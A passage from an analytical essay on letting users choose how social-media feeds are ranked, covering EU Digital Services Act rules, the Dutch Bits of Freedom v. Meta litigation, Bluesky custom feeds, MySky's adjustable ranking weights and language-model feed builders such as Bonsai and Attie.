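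Wolfram's commission could give providers the wrong incentive. If it grew with the platform's advertising income, a provider would earn more when its users scrolled for longer, even though many of them would be trying to scroll less. Subscriptions would avoid this, but few people may want to pay for something they now get free. Masnick's own examples are discouraging. Deja News built a popular search engine for Usenet, an early discussion network that ran on an open protocol, but never found a workable business model, and Google bought it in 2001. OpenSSL, security software that much of the internet relied on, had only one person working on it full-time when programmers found a serious flaw in it in 2014.

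Masnick hoped that tokens would solve this, because their holders would profit as the protocol grew. But tokens also reward growth in use, whether or not it benefits people. Masnick recognises this risk and relies on competition to limit it, for example from an app that promises to show its users less. He also calls much of the proposal speculative.

### Whether people would choose, and choose well

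Masnick concedes that a system of protocols may be too complicated for most people, who don't want to fiddle with settings. He and Wolfram both answer that users would pick a ready-made service from an organisation they trusted, and that services would compete to be easy to use. This should help, but MovieLens also offered ready-made options, and only about a quarter of its long-standing users ever switched.

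Competition might still benefit people who never switch. Masnick argues that Google has a reason to treat Gmail users well because they can leave easily. A platform that feared losing users to an outside ranking service might likewise improve its default feed. This would only work if enough users were ready to leave, and if they left because the feed served them badly. If they left for whichever service was hardest to stop using, the platform would make its own feed harder to stop using too.

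### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to Facebook and Instagram since 2023, leaves ranking with the platform but regulates what users can choose. Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), a court filing by a Dutch digital rights group, and the law firm DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) explain the DSA's three relevant articles.

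Article 27 requires online platforms to state in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems, meaning the most important criteria for choosing what to show and the reasons some count more than others. Where users have more than one option, the platform must also let them select and change their preferred one through a control they can reach directly and easily from the screen where the ranked items appear.

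Article 38 applies only to "very large" online platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates. Each of their recommender systems must have at least one option that is not based on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will like or do. A chronological feed is the usual example. Article 25 bans what are commonly called dark patterns, designs that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to make free and informed choices.

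These rules avoid most of the problems Keller identifies, since no outsider receives friends' data and nobody has to pay a new company. But the platform writes both options, so nobody competes to make the alternative good. Bits of Freedom argues that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a financial interest in keeping users on the profiled feed. Article 38 also guarantees only an option that is not based on profiling, which doesn't help someone who wants a calmer feed that is still tailored to her interests.

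The duty to disclose parameters may help people judge a policy they can't inspect, but only to a point. Wolfram told the Senate that most of the features ranking software learns don't correspond to any concept people have a word for. A platform can truthfully list "posts you are likely to comment on" as a criterion but be unable to explain much about how its software predicts that.

### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

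In April 2025, Bits of Freedom and other European groups complained to the Irish regulator that Meta was breaking these rules (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). After talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom sued in the Amsterdam District Court in September. It used an urgent procedure because the Netherlands had a parliamentary election on 29 October. According to its filing, about 9.9 million people in the country used Facebook and 8.2 million used Instagram.

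Meta had offered chronological feeds on both platforms since March 2022, but closing and reopening the app brought back the profiled feed, and moving to another section could do the same. Users who sorted comments by date had to do so again for each post. On the apps, they had to return to the profiled feed to read their direct messages.

The court ruled on 2 October 2025. It looked at each screen separately to see whether users could easily find the option without profiling, and the CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* lists its findings:

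| Screen | Was the option easy to find? |
|---|---|
| Instagram home, iPhone app and website | Yes, users could switch directly from "For you" |
| Instagram home, Android app | No, it was hidden behind the Instagram logo |
| Instagram Reels (short videos) | No, it was behind a label or appeared only after a swipe |
| Facebook home | No, users had to go through a separate menu |
| Facebook Reels | No, there was no such option |
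| Comments on both platforms | Yes |

Meta's search page did not count as an alternative to the Reels feed, because searching for videos is different from having them recommended.

*Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the main passages of the court's reasoning against the automatic reset. The court reasoned that a user must act deliberately to select the feed without profiling, and that moving to another section of the app cannot plausibly be taken as a decision to give that feed up. It held that making users choose "again and again" was incompatible with Article 27. It also held that this was a dark pattern under Article 25, because it wore users down until they stopped trying. A preferred option must therefore last until the user changes it.

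A setting that expires when the app closes lets a user choose how her feed is ranked for one session, but not from then on. If she opens Instagram ten times a day, she has to switch 3,650 times a year to get the feed she wants, each time at the worst moment, just as the profiled feed appears on her screen. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation, choosing a lunch restaurant in the morning helps only if the choice still holds at noon. A lasting setting comes closer to this, although she can still return to the profiled feed at any time with a tap or two.

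The court gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices last across sections and sessions, and to make the option easy to find on the screens that had failed this requirement. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. The court refused to order Meta to add labels such as "Profiled" to the screens or to disclose more about its parameters.

The court did not rule on the features missing from the chronological feed, such as direct messages, because Bits of Freedom had complained about their absence without making a specific demand. If a feed lacks direct messages, people may reject it for reasons unrelated to its ranking.

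### The appeals

Meta argued that it could not make the changes in two weeks and would need six to twelve months. By late October it had revised this to about three months, and it asked the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) to suspend the order until 31 January 2026. It said the changes affected the core of its systems and needed testing as well as approval from Apple and Google. The court agreed that Meta needed more time but counted the three months from the original ruling, so the deadline became 31 December, two months after the election that had made the case urgent.

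Meta told the court that it had made the changes on 6 January for all but about 4% of users, who would have to wait until mid-March because of technical faults. By then it had withdrawn its main objections from the appeal. It still denied breaking the law but wanted to argue the point in full proceedings. On 10 March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance instead of 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

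The judges also rejected Bits of Freedom's argument that the small "v" beside "For you" on Instagram did not make it clear enough that there was another feed. They found it plausible that people recognise the symbol as a drop-down menu. They may be right, but people who recognise it may still have no reason to open it.

In May 2026 Bits of Freedom, the claimant, reported that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews how lower courts applied the law but does not re-examine the facts. Fabbri notes that the old interface could return if Meta wins. In August the group's policy adviser, Rejo Zenger, wrote in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) that they had never used Meta's platforms as much as in the previous few months, because they were checking whether the company was obeying the court.

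The orders cover only users in the Netherlands. But the Dutch government told the lower house of parliament that the court had interpreted existing EU rules and had not created a stricter national one. If so, users in other EU countries have the same rights, though someone still has to enforce them. Meta maintains that the European Commission and European regulators should do this, not national courts. According to Fabbri, the Commission had still not published an official interpretation of what Article 27 requires of these controls by the end of July 2026.

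That month the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over addictive design. It said Meta had not properly assessed how features such as highly personalised recommendations feed the urge to keep scrolling and put the brain into "autopilot mode". This mode resembles the impulsive system 1 in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. In the United States, Meta reached a settlement with 47 states in August 2026 that addressed a similar problem by changing the product for everyone. Joop's *Meta betaalt miljarden vanwege verslavende functies Instagram en Facebook*, a Dutch summary of a New York Times report, says Meta agreed to end endless scrolling and set a daily limit of two hours on Instagram and Facebook. Such rules also reach people who never open a settings menu, but they give users no say over how their feeds are ranked.

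### Whether anyone switches

In July 2026, Fabbri still treated how many people will use the choice that Bits of Freedom won for them as an open question. The Commission had invited bids in August 2025 for research into how users interact with recommender systems, including how often they switch to an option without profiling.

Figures on feed choice from before January 2026 would be hard to interpret for Dutch users of Meta's platforms, because every switch to the chronological feed soon expired. Someone who chose that feed once a week and otherwise let the app reset would look almost the same as someone who preferred the profiled feed. With the new setting, a better measure is the share of people who switch and are still on the chronological feed one or three months later. Meta could also compare the 4% who kept the old interface until March with everyone else, provided that the faults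 did not affect an unusual group of users.

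## Bluesky: a hundred thousand feeds to choose from

In March 2023 Jay Graber, then chief executive of the social network Bluesky, proposed replacing a single company's "master algorithm" with a "marketplace of algorithms". In *Algorithmic choice*, Graber (2023) argues that a network's algorithm matters more than the look of its app because it directs people's attention. Some users distrusted algorithms so much that they wanted only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. Graber replies that this is also an algorithm, though a very simple one, and that the real problem is that users can't see how their feeds work and can't change them. In *Bluesky and the AT Protocol*, a paper by the network's developers, Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues (2024) add that newcomers need recommendations because they don't yet follow many accounts.

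In May 2023 Bluesky began letting anyone publish a custom feed, a ranking policy that other users can add to their app. Users pin the feeds they like to their home screen and swipe between them. The company supplied the first six feeds, but by July outsiders had built the vast majority. Bluesky's *Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds* (2023), published that month, compared custom feeds to "super-powered hashtags or lists". Feed makers play roughly the same role as the middleware companies in the heavy version of Fukuyama's proposal, except that Bluesky keeps control of basic moderation.

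### What happens when a user opens a feed

A custom feed runs on its maker's own server or on one that belongs to a feed-building service. Two guides for developers, Bluesky's *Custom Feeds* and AT Protocol's *Write a Custom Feed*, describe what happens when someone opens, say, a gardening feed:

1. Her app asks Bluesky's servers for the feed.
2. Bluesky's servers look up where the feed is hosted and send a request there. The request carries a digital signature that identifies her.
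3. The feed's server returns a list of post identifiers in the order in which the posts should appear. It doesn't send the posts themselves.
4. Bluesky's servers fetch the text, pictures, author details and like counts for each post on the list, and send the result to her app.

The app then applies her moderation settings, which may hide some of the posts. Users can subscribe to moderation services that other people run, but they can't unsubscribe from Bluesky's own (Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues, 2024, *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky*). Bluesky can also remove a post or an account entirely, whatever feed a user has chosen.

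Otherwise the maker can put anything on the list, and can draw on a live stream of all the network's public posts, likes, reposts and follows. This is an advantage over Wolfram's ranking providers, who might have been able to reorder only what the platform had already selected. Keller's worry about friends' data also mostly goes away, because the posts a feed's maker processes are already public.

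People who open a feed give up some privacy, because its maker can record who they are and when they visited. Bluesky's app can also send the maker reports of what they did there, through a channel documented in Bluesky's *app.bsky.feed.sendInteractions*. Tangled's *Bluesky app fork with some witchin' additions*, a modified copy of the app's code, permits reports of which posts a user saw, liked, reposted or answered, and of when they pressed "show more like this" or "show less like this", but not of clicks on links or profiles.

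Accounts differ on how much data Bluesky sends outsiders. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, interviewed 24 feed makers and two developers of feed-building tools. One maker told them that Bluesky now sends outsiders the same detailed data it uses for Discover, its own personalized feed. One of the developers said that Discover still had an advantage, because Bluesky can collect clicks and views that others can't. The code supports the developer's claim about clicks but not the claim about views. Feed makers can't see who has pinned a feed, because pins are private.

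Users usually know little about the rule they have chosen. Some feed-building tools publish the definitions of the feeds they host, but for most feeds a user can see only the description and the posts. The rule can also change after she has chosen it, so she has to trust the feed's maker. One maker turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another worried that someone could buy a popular feed and use it to push an agenda without its users finding out.

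### Many feeds, few of them popular

By September 2026, Bluesky had 45 million users and more than 100,000 custom feeds. In January of that year, Zhou and colleagues had collected data on 88,302 feeds made by 41,955 people. Users can like a feed just as they can like a post, and the researchers measured popularity by likes because Bluesky makes them public but not pins or visits. About 39,000 feeds had no likes. The other 49,069 had a median of 3 likes and a mean of 26.9, and the most popular had 50,757.

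| Likes | Share of feeds with at least one like |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 77.0% |
| 11 to 100 | 20.2% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 2.5% |
| More than 1,000 | 0.2% (121 feeds) |

The 121 feeds in the last row must have received at least 13% of the 1.3 million likes, and probably received far more.

Likes are a rough guide to use. Somebody may like a feed and never open it again, or read it every day without liking it. For You, a personalized feed, had about 72,000 users a day in April 2026, but its website lists only "over 50K" likes, so likes may understate how much people use the biggest feeds. For 78.8% of all feeds, nobody had liked both the feed and any of its latest posts (up to 500 per feed). Some of these feeds may have silent readers, but many are probably abandoned.

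The pattern was similar in April 2024, when Balduf and colleagues found 40,398 working feeds. Of these, 9.4% had never shown a post and 21.8% had shown none in the past month. The number of feeds roughly doubled by January 2026, while accounts grew about sixfold, from 5.5 million to 33 million. The two teams counted feeds slightly differently, but people who joined later seem to have been less likely to make a feed.

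Most feeds appear to work by matching keywords. The AT Protocol guide's example is a feed of posts that mention goblins, gremlins, wizards or chaos, newest first. Of the 24 makers whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed, 23 used keywords, sometimes with a list of approved accounts. The researchers tried to classify all the feeds with a language model, but too many had no description or almost no recent posts, so the evidence on feeds in general is older and less direct. In 2024, SkyFeed, a tool for building feeds from simple rules, hosted 85.86% of all feeds. Personalized feeds, which show different posts to different users, made up 0.09%, or about 36 feeds, but Balduf and colleagues found them among the most popular.

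### Unpaid makers

Critics of middleware asked how its providers would earn a living, and on Bluesky most of them don't. The owner of one of the largest news feeds told Zhou and colleagues that adverts had brought in an estimated $2,000 to $3,000 over a year, and that about half went to related software projects. One of the two tool developers had about 150 donors and had once received $1,000 from Bluesky, but server costs had outgrown the donations. In March 2026 SkyFeed's developer announced that the service was struggling, although it still hosted more feeds than any other service. If it closed, many people would lose feeds through no fault of the feeds' makers.

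Some feed makers may gain followers instead of money. Balduf and colleagues found that people whose feeds had more likes also tended to have more followers (a correlation of 0.53), and concluded that a good feed attracts followers. It seems at least as likely that people with many followers get likes for their feeds more easily.

All the feed makers interviewed also said they rarely get feedback from users, who have no way to send it through the feed itself. Most makers rely on counts of visits or likes, which can show that people are leaving but not why.

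A feed with three likes may still suit its three users very well, and several makers started by building one just for themselves. One interviewee said visitor numbers hardly mattered because the feed was "my own thing that I'm happy to share". But Masnick and Wolfram hoped that providers would compete for users, and a hobbyist who ignores those numbers has little reason to compete.

### For You

The most-liked custom feed, For You, selects posts by shared likes rather than keywords. It was made by a developer known as Spacecowboy. For You's *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky* explains that it "finds people who liked the same posts as you" and shows what else they have liked recently. If a user and a stranger have both liked the same drawing of a heron and the same joke about Latin, the stranger's other recent likes may appear in the user's feed. The method is related to that of the MovieLens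 Warrior, which compared films by how the same people had rated them.

The feed's ranking doesn't depend on whom a user follows. The feed treats "show more like this" as a like, and counts authors as having liked their own posts, so a post with no likes can still appear. When a user presses "show less like this", the feed gives less weight to the people who liked that post. Blocking an account has no effect on the ranking. Some users evidently thought it did, since the site includes an answer for people who keep blocking accounts over a topic they dislike and can't understand why similar posts still appear.

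Spacecowboy explains in *Serving the For You feed* that the feed runs on a gaming computer in a living room and costs about $30 a month. Spacecowboy pays this and doesn't want donations. Someone with no advertisers or investors can therefore serve tens of thousands of people a day, which partly answers the objection about cost, at least while Spacecowboy keeps running the feed as a hobby.

For You became the most-liked custom feed as Zhou and colleagues were finishing their paper. They take this as a sign that popular feeds in an open system still reproduce the personalized algorithms of the big platforms. That is a fair description of the method, but For You has different incentives and relies on likes, which take a little more thought than clicks or pauses. Reading angry arguments without liking them won't make For You show someone more of them.

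The feed's popularity also shows that the two kinds of judgement can work together. Its users chose a policy that learns from their reactions to single posts. Spacecowboy also uses such reactions to improve the feed. In one test lasting more than a month, some users had the existing version and others a modified one. The modified version drew 160,938 presses of "show less", compared with 169,848 for the existing one, and 43,795 presses of "show more", compared with 41,425. These differences of about 5% suggest that the modified version's posts were slightly better, but nobody asked users which version they would rather keep.

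Wiggins (2026), in *A Bluesky feed for one*, went further and built a feed just for himself. He found Discover too random and thought For You gave too much weight to the accounts he followed, though For You ignores who a user follows. He may have liked many of those accounts' posts, which would make the feed look much the same. If a programmer can misread a ranking rule from its outputs, other users probably can too.

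Wiggins could have written any rule he wanted, but he had tried filtering posts by hand and found it too much work as his interests changed. Instead, he trained a small model on his own likes, reposts and replies. He soon noticed that he often liked posts out of politeness or to support a friend, which made those likes misleading training data, so he now uses likes mainly to train his algorithm. His use of Bluesky tripled within a month, and he is delighted with the feed, whereas a similar rise on a platform that maximises engagement could be a bad sign. He expects to tire of the feed's narrowness eventually.

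### Paper Skygest

Paper Skygest is a feed for people who want to keep up with academic research. It shows posts about papers from the accounts a user follows, newest first. A post qualifies if it links to a site that hosts papers or contains at least three keywords typical of paper announcements. Greenwood and Garg (2026) describe in *Paper Skygest* how they built the feed at Cornell Tech and what happened after its launch in March 2025.

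The feed attracted users through an announcement on Bluesky and word of mouth. Over the first six months it averaged 1,029 users a day and 1,614 a week. About 810 people, half of the weekly users, used it on at least five days of the week. This regular use is better evidence of a lasting preference than a like, since users had to swipe to the feed each time.

About half of the users whom Greenwood and Garg followed for 16 weeks hardly used the feed after the first week. The rest used it only slightly less at the end than in their second week, but this overstates how well the feed kept its users. The researchers grouped people by their total use, so anyone who stopped early would have been counted among the light users.

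The feed also shows that likes can be unreliable. Users were four times as likely to like a post at the top of the feed as one that never rose above fifth place. Paper Skygest orders posts by recency, not by predicted enjoyment, so the top post is unlikely to be four times as good. The main analysis counted only likes within 30 seconds of opening the feed, which favours posts near the top, but the pattern held over longer periods. A system that treated these likes as a direct measure of quality would overrate the posts it had already placed first.

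One user wrote that the Paper Skygest feed had made Bluesky useful for following research again, after politics had taken over her home feed. She was judging the whole feed, which she could not have done by liking a single paper.

### Choosing a subject or choosing a ranking

A gardening feed is technically a ranking policy, but someone who adds it has mainly chosen a subject. That choice doesn't show whether she would like calmer posts, more varied posts or posts from less famous people. For You and Discover both cover any subject and differ in how they select posts, so choosing between them is closer to what MovieLens users did when they switched between the Warrior and the Wizard. The 1.3 million likes include both kinds of choice, in unknown proportions.

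Some people choose a feed for its community. Of the 24 feed makers interviewed, 20 saw their job as looking after a community, and one compared it to being a librarian. Someone who disliked the ranking of such a feed might stay for the people in it. These feeds are probably less common than the interviews suggest. In the larger dataset, 67.5% of feeds had no post by their own maker among the latest 500, and Zhou and colleagues infer that most makers only want to deliver content.

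A few custom feeds rank or select posts by something other than subject or predicted interest. Quiet Posters favours people who seldom post, and one art feed shows only artists with few followers. A user would find it hard to get either result by liking individual posts in an ordinary feed. But users can't adjust these feeds, so anyone who wants a somewhat different mixture has to find another maker's feed or build their own. MySky instead lets users adjust the ranking rule.

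Even a feed that only filters by subject can help users resist temptation. Bluesky suggests following news through a separate feed, so that reading it becomes a deliberate decision. A researcher who opens Paper Skygest sees no angry political posts unless they mention a paper. She can still swipe to her other feeds, but Bluesky also lets her remove Discover from her home screen, and restoring it takes more effort than a swipe.

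### How many people leave the default feeds

In 2023 Bluesky acknowledged that "defaults are still powerful" even when users have many alternatives. New users start with a few feeds. According to Michigan Public's *Traffic on Bluesky, an X competitor, is up 500% since the election* (2024), there were three in November 2024: one for accounts the user follows, one for what the user's friends follow, and Discover. Bluesky does not seem to have published how many people remove these feeds or spend most of their time in other feeds.

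The public data allow only rough estimates of how many people use feeds. In spring 2024, 139,033 users had liked at least one feed, about 2.5% of the accounts that existed then, and they had liked 2.1 feeds each on average (Quelle and Bovet 2024, *Bluesky*). By January 2026, the feeds in Zhou and colleagues' data had 1.3 million likes. Even if every like came from a different person, only 4% of accounts would have liked a feed. At two likes per person, the figure would be 2%. However, many accounts are dormant, and people can use a feed without liking it.

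For You's usage gives a better estimate for active users. Spacecowboy compares its 72,000 daily users with the roughly one million people who like something on Bluesky each day, which gives about 7%. The true share must be lower, because many people read Bluesky without liking anything. But this is only one feed, so the share who use some custom feed could be considerably higher. Neither figure shows how many people have left the defaults, since people who use For You may also use Discover.

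Low use wouldn't necessarily mean people prefer the defaults. Several makers complained to Zhou and colleagues that new users don't know custom feeds exist. One said the app's feed directory had shown the same top feeds for two years, all in English and many about the United States. Another had sent thousands of messages to tell people about feeds.

Bluesky could find out much more from data it already has. The most useful figures would be the share of active users who have removed Discover and the share of posts that people read in each feed. A survey could then ask users who kept Discover whether they had ever tried another feed. The company continues to work on Discover, the default feed. In Off Protocol's August 2026 interview *Not Just Us*, Graber's successor, Toni Schneider, listed a better Discover feed among the year's improvements. Schneider also said of moderation that many users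 don't want to see the details and "just want it to work". If the same is true of feeds, improving Discover may do more for most users than adding another thousand feeds.

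## MySky: a feed whose ranking rule users can adjust

MySky is a custom Bluesky feed with a settings panel where users can change how it ranks posts. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University presented it in September 2026. *GreenEarth is now MySky* (Stray, 2026) reports over 60,000 daily users, not far below For You's April figure. The team dropped the earlier name, GreenEarth, because most people thought the feed was about climate change.

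### From millions of posts to one feed

MySky first gathers candidate posts from four sources. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) shows settings that give 30% of the weight to accounts the user follows, 20% to posts those accounts liked, 25% to authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25% to posts that are popular across the network. Raising one share lowers the others. Users can also choose how far back the feed goes, from a few hours to a week.

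Each candidate post then gets two scores. The first is the probability that this user will like, share or answer the post, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*, which Stray wrote. Software estimates this probability by turning users and posts into lists of numbers and comparing them, much as the MovieLens Wizard did with films. The second score measures how constructive the post is. MySky combines the two into a single number, using weights that start out equal and that the user can change. A separate slider controls politics.

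Finally, MySky reorders the posts, penalizing repeated authors and topics. Unlike scores given to each post separately, these penalties depend on what is already in the feed. A reader who tires of angry posts needs a penalty of this kind, but these cover only authors and topics, so ten angry posts by ten people on ten subjects could still get through.

### What counts as constructive

*Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that a post can express anger or strong disagreement and still count as constructive if it helps people relate to each other across a difference. Reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect raise a post's score, while generalization, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity lower it. The score builds on classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Stray and DiResta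 chose this approach after their work on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, an experiment with less divisive feeds.

Users can choose how much constructiveness counts, but not how it is defined. A user who thinks moral outrage is the right response to an injustice can only turn the whole score down, which also reduces the weight on curiosity and reasoning. Tech and Social Cohesion acknowledges the related problem that Philadelphia, Lagos and Karachi have different conflicts, so different posts will bring people together in each city. The project may eventually consider both what a post says and who responds well to it.

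### What moving a slider does

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on engagement. Leaving aside the politics slider and the penalties, a simple way to combine the scores is

score = w × engagement + (1 − w) × constructiveness

Post A, a furious attack on a politician, scores 0.9 on engagement and 0.2 on constructiveness. Post B, a nurse's account of why she disagrees with the same politician, scores 0.5 on engagement and 0.8 on constructiveness.

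| Weight on engagement | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

B ranks first at equal weights, and A overtakes it only when w passes 0.6. In general, if one post leads by a on engagement and the other leads by b on constructiveness, the more engaging post ranks higher when w exceeds the threshold b/(a + b). By moving the slider from 0.5 to 0.7, the user therefore chooses a different policy, which reverses the order of every pair of posts whose threshold lies between those values, including posts not yet written. If she had disliked post A instead, the feed would have had to guess which other posts her dislike applied to.

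The weight also limits how much her later behaviour can change the ranking. Suppose she can't resist replying to furious posts, and the software learns to predict those replies. At equal weights, a post with a constructiveness score of 0.2 can't score more than 0.6, even if the software predicts a reply with certainty, so it stays below B. MySky still learns from her reactions to single posts, but she decides how much they affect the ranking.

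However, a slider can't produce every ordering she might want. Suppose post C scores 0.65 on engagement and 0.45 on constructiveness, and she prefers this compromise to both A and B. No weight puts C first. At w = 0.6, for instance, C scores 0.57, while A and B each score 0.62. Setting weights gives her many more policies than a menu of finished feeds would, but they all rank posts by a weighted sum of the same scores.

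### Describing a feed in words

A third way of choosing is for the user to write down what she wants and have a language model apply it to each post.

| Way of choosing | What the user needs to know | What limits her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a finished feed | Whether she likes what it shows | Which feeds other people have made |
| Setting weights | Which qualities she wants more of | Which qualities the feed's makers score |
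| Describing a feed | How to put what she wants into words | How the model interprets her words, and what data it has |

Stray's team plans to add this third method to MySky. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) had already built and tested such a system for Bluesky. A user describes a feed in a text box, and a language model suggests sources and a list of what to include or limit. She can edit both. The model then scores each post from 0 to 10 according to her list, so she writes the policy once instead of judging each post herself. A post she "strongly prefers" gets 8 to 10, one she wants less often gets 1 or 2, and one she never wants to see gets 0 and is removed from the feed. She also chooses how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the final order.

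Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Seven other people read the instructions for 14 of these feeds and rated a sample of the posts. They judged 70% relevant, 16% not relevant, and 7% to be posts that Bonsai should have excluded. These ratings show that the model followed the instructions fairly well, but they don't measure whether the participants wanted what they had asked for. Even 7% could be a lot for someone who wrote the instructions to avoid distressing posts.

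Four participants put a good deal of work into their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five were content with their first attempt and changed little. The other six were disappointed with their first feed, and either gave up on it or built another. One of them had asked for posts from people nearby, but Bonsai had no data on where people were. It suggested posts anyway, without making clear that it couldn't do what the user had asked. A slider is less likely to mislead people in this way because its makers have to connect it to something the software can measure.

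Some participants also had trouble saying what they wanted. One found it "pretty hard to do" when trying to describe their sense of humour. Another wanted to see less of a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt wrong writing this down when other people had to live through it. So a written description can leave out a real preference because the user can't express it or is ashamed of it. Several participants would have liked to point to example posts instead, which suggests that judging single outputs is useful for filling gaps in a description.

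One participant enjoyed liking and replying to posts without worrying about what the feed would learn from it. But a feed that follows written instructions adapts only when users edit the instructions, and one Bonsai user admitted wanting "to be more in control" but also "to continue to be lazy".

Bluesky has its own app for describing feeds, Attie, which runs on Anthropic's Claude model. The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026) reports that Graber stepped back from running Bluesky to build it. Attie also draws on users' past activity, which would show what they had been talking about and what they liked, according to *TechCrunch*, quoted in *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*. This saves effort, but it could make it harder for someone to get a feed that differs from her habits.

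Many Bluesky users disliked Attie on principle. Tangermann (2026), in *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI*, describes the reaction to its launch in March 2026. A beta tester writing for Techdirt was much more positive, though Masnick, who runs the site, is on Bluesky's board. In September, Zhou and colleagues noted that the tool was still in beta and separate from the main app. heise online's *Bluesky bohrt KI-Tool „Attie“ auf* (2026) reported that by October Bluesky had extended Attie beyond building feeds but preferred to advertise it on X rather than to its own users. If few people use Attie, the reason may be that they distrust AI, so low use would be weak evidence about whether people want to describe their feeds.

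Cost is another obstacle. Running all of MySky's software costs thousands of dollars a month, far more than For You costs. El Malki and colleagues say that having a large language model read every post would be too slow and expensive for a big platform. They suggest using the language model to help users set their goals and leaving most of the ranking to cheaper models.

### Rules and signals on the large platforms

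Large platforms have begun to offer similar controls, but some of these change the ranking rule much less than they appear to. *A complete guide to Bluesky* (Suder, 2024) recommends the "Show less like this" option on Bluesky's Discover feed. This option gives the algorithm one more signal to learn from, but doesn't tell the user how much that signal counts. One Bonsai participant complained that Bluesky kept showing the kind of posts they had asked to see less of, while another said the equivalent button on Twitter worked well.

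A feed control passes a useful test if the user's later clicks can't outweigh her choice. The MySky example passes because equal weights keep post A below post B however often she replies to posts like A. A request to see less of something fails if the algorithm counts it as one reaction among thousands.

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" is harder to classify. It lists the topics the system has inferred a user is interested in and lets her say what she wants. According to Instagram's description of the feature, reproduced by the Civic Tech Field Guide, language models can now name a cluster of similar posts, for example "men's fashion". This partly solves the problem of nameless features that Wolfram described to the Senate. But a user who removes a topic still can't tell whether she has banned it or only made it less likely to appear. If she can edit only topics, she also can't ask for calmer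 posts on the same topics.

El Malki and colleagues mention that Threads has also announced more detailed control over topics, and that Elon Musk has promised to let X users adjust their feeds by asking the AI model Grok. They warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company points to controls that few people use while leaving its ranking mostly unchanged. A plain-language request to Grok could change the ranking rule or only add a signal to it, and the user would see the same text box either way.

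### Whether users can predict what a setting will do

Even platform operators can misjudge a ranking weight. When Facebook added reactions such as "Wow" and "Angry", it gave them more weight than a like. Its research found that people were seeing a lot of misinformation and clickbait as a result, and the company reversed the change, according to Tech Policy Press' *Algorithms don't make the rules*. A user with a slider has far less data than Facebook, but she can move the slider back as soon as she dislikes the result.

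Equal weights can also be misleading. If the predicted chance that a user will engage ranges from 0.02 to 0.10 across posts, while constructiveness ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, then setting both weights to 0.5 lets constructiveness decide almost every comparison. A feed can avoid this by putting the scores on a common scale before weighting them. Bonsai does something similar by combining each post's positions in three separate rankings instead of its raw scores.

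MySky's "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel shows where a post came from and how each part of the ranking affected its position. If post A appeared in a feed with equal weights, the panel could show that engagement supplied 0.45 of its 0.55 points. The user would then know which slider to move, which eases the credit assignment problem. But she also needs to know which posts would replace it, and the panel only explains posts she has already seen. Bonsai's users could usually connect a post to something they had asked for, but several still didn't know which changes would improve their feed. El Malki and colleagues recommend previews of what a change would do.

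An older experiment gives some support to previews. The FeedVis tool showed Facebook users their unfiltered feed beside the one the algorithm had selected, and many learned for the first time that there was an algorithm. Karrie Karahalios, one of the researchers, said that 83% of participants changed their behaviour afterwards and most liked Facebook more, according to Fortune's *How do you govern a hidden fluid and amoral algorithm* (2015). FeedVis compared two whole feeds, so its results support a preview better than a panel about single posts. They also don't show whether people could predict a setting's effect. MySky could test this by showing users two sample feeds and asking which one a new setting would produce.

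### How many people move the sliders

The figure of 60,000 daily users doesn't show how many have changed a setting. Tech and Social Cohesion says that thousands of people are "curating" their feeds with MySky, but those who never open the panel use it as a finished feed, just as others use For You, and get the balance that Stray and DiResta set. They may have chosen MySky because it favours constructive posts or because a friend recommended it.

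Evidence from other systems suggests that many people will leave the sliders alone. Most MovieLens users never switched algorithms, and those who later had a slider for variety hardly used it. A third of the Bonsai participants made few changes after their first attempt, even though they had volunteered to try a feed builder. Zhou and colleagues argue that constant adjustment is a poor fit for feeds because people mostly open them for entertainment. They see more promise in systems such as Compass, where a platform's algorithm largely determines the feed and users make small changes to it.

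MySky could measure the influence of its default by randomly assigning new users different starting weights on engagement, say 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the three groups had similar settings after a few months, those settings would probably reflect what people want. If most people kept their starting weights, the equal weights would reflect Stray and DiResta's preferences much more than their users' preferences.

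## X: what happened when users were moved between two feeds

In the summer of 2023, every user of X, formerly Twitter, had two feeds. The algorithmic "For you" feed added posts from accounts the user didn't follow and moved popular posts up. The "Following" feed showed only posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and reported the results in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

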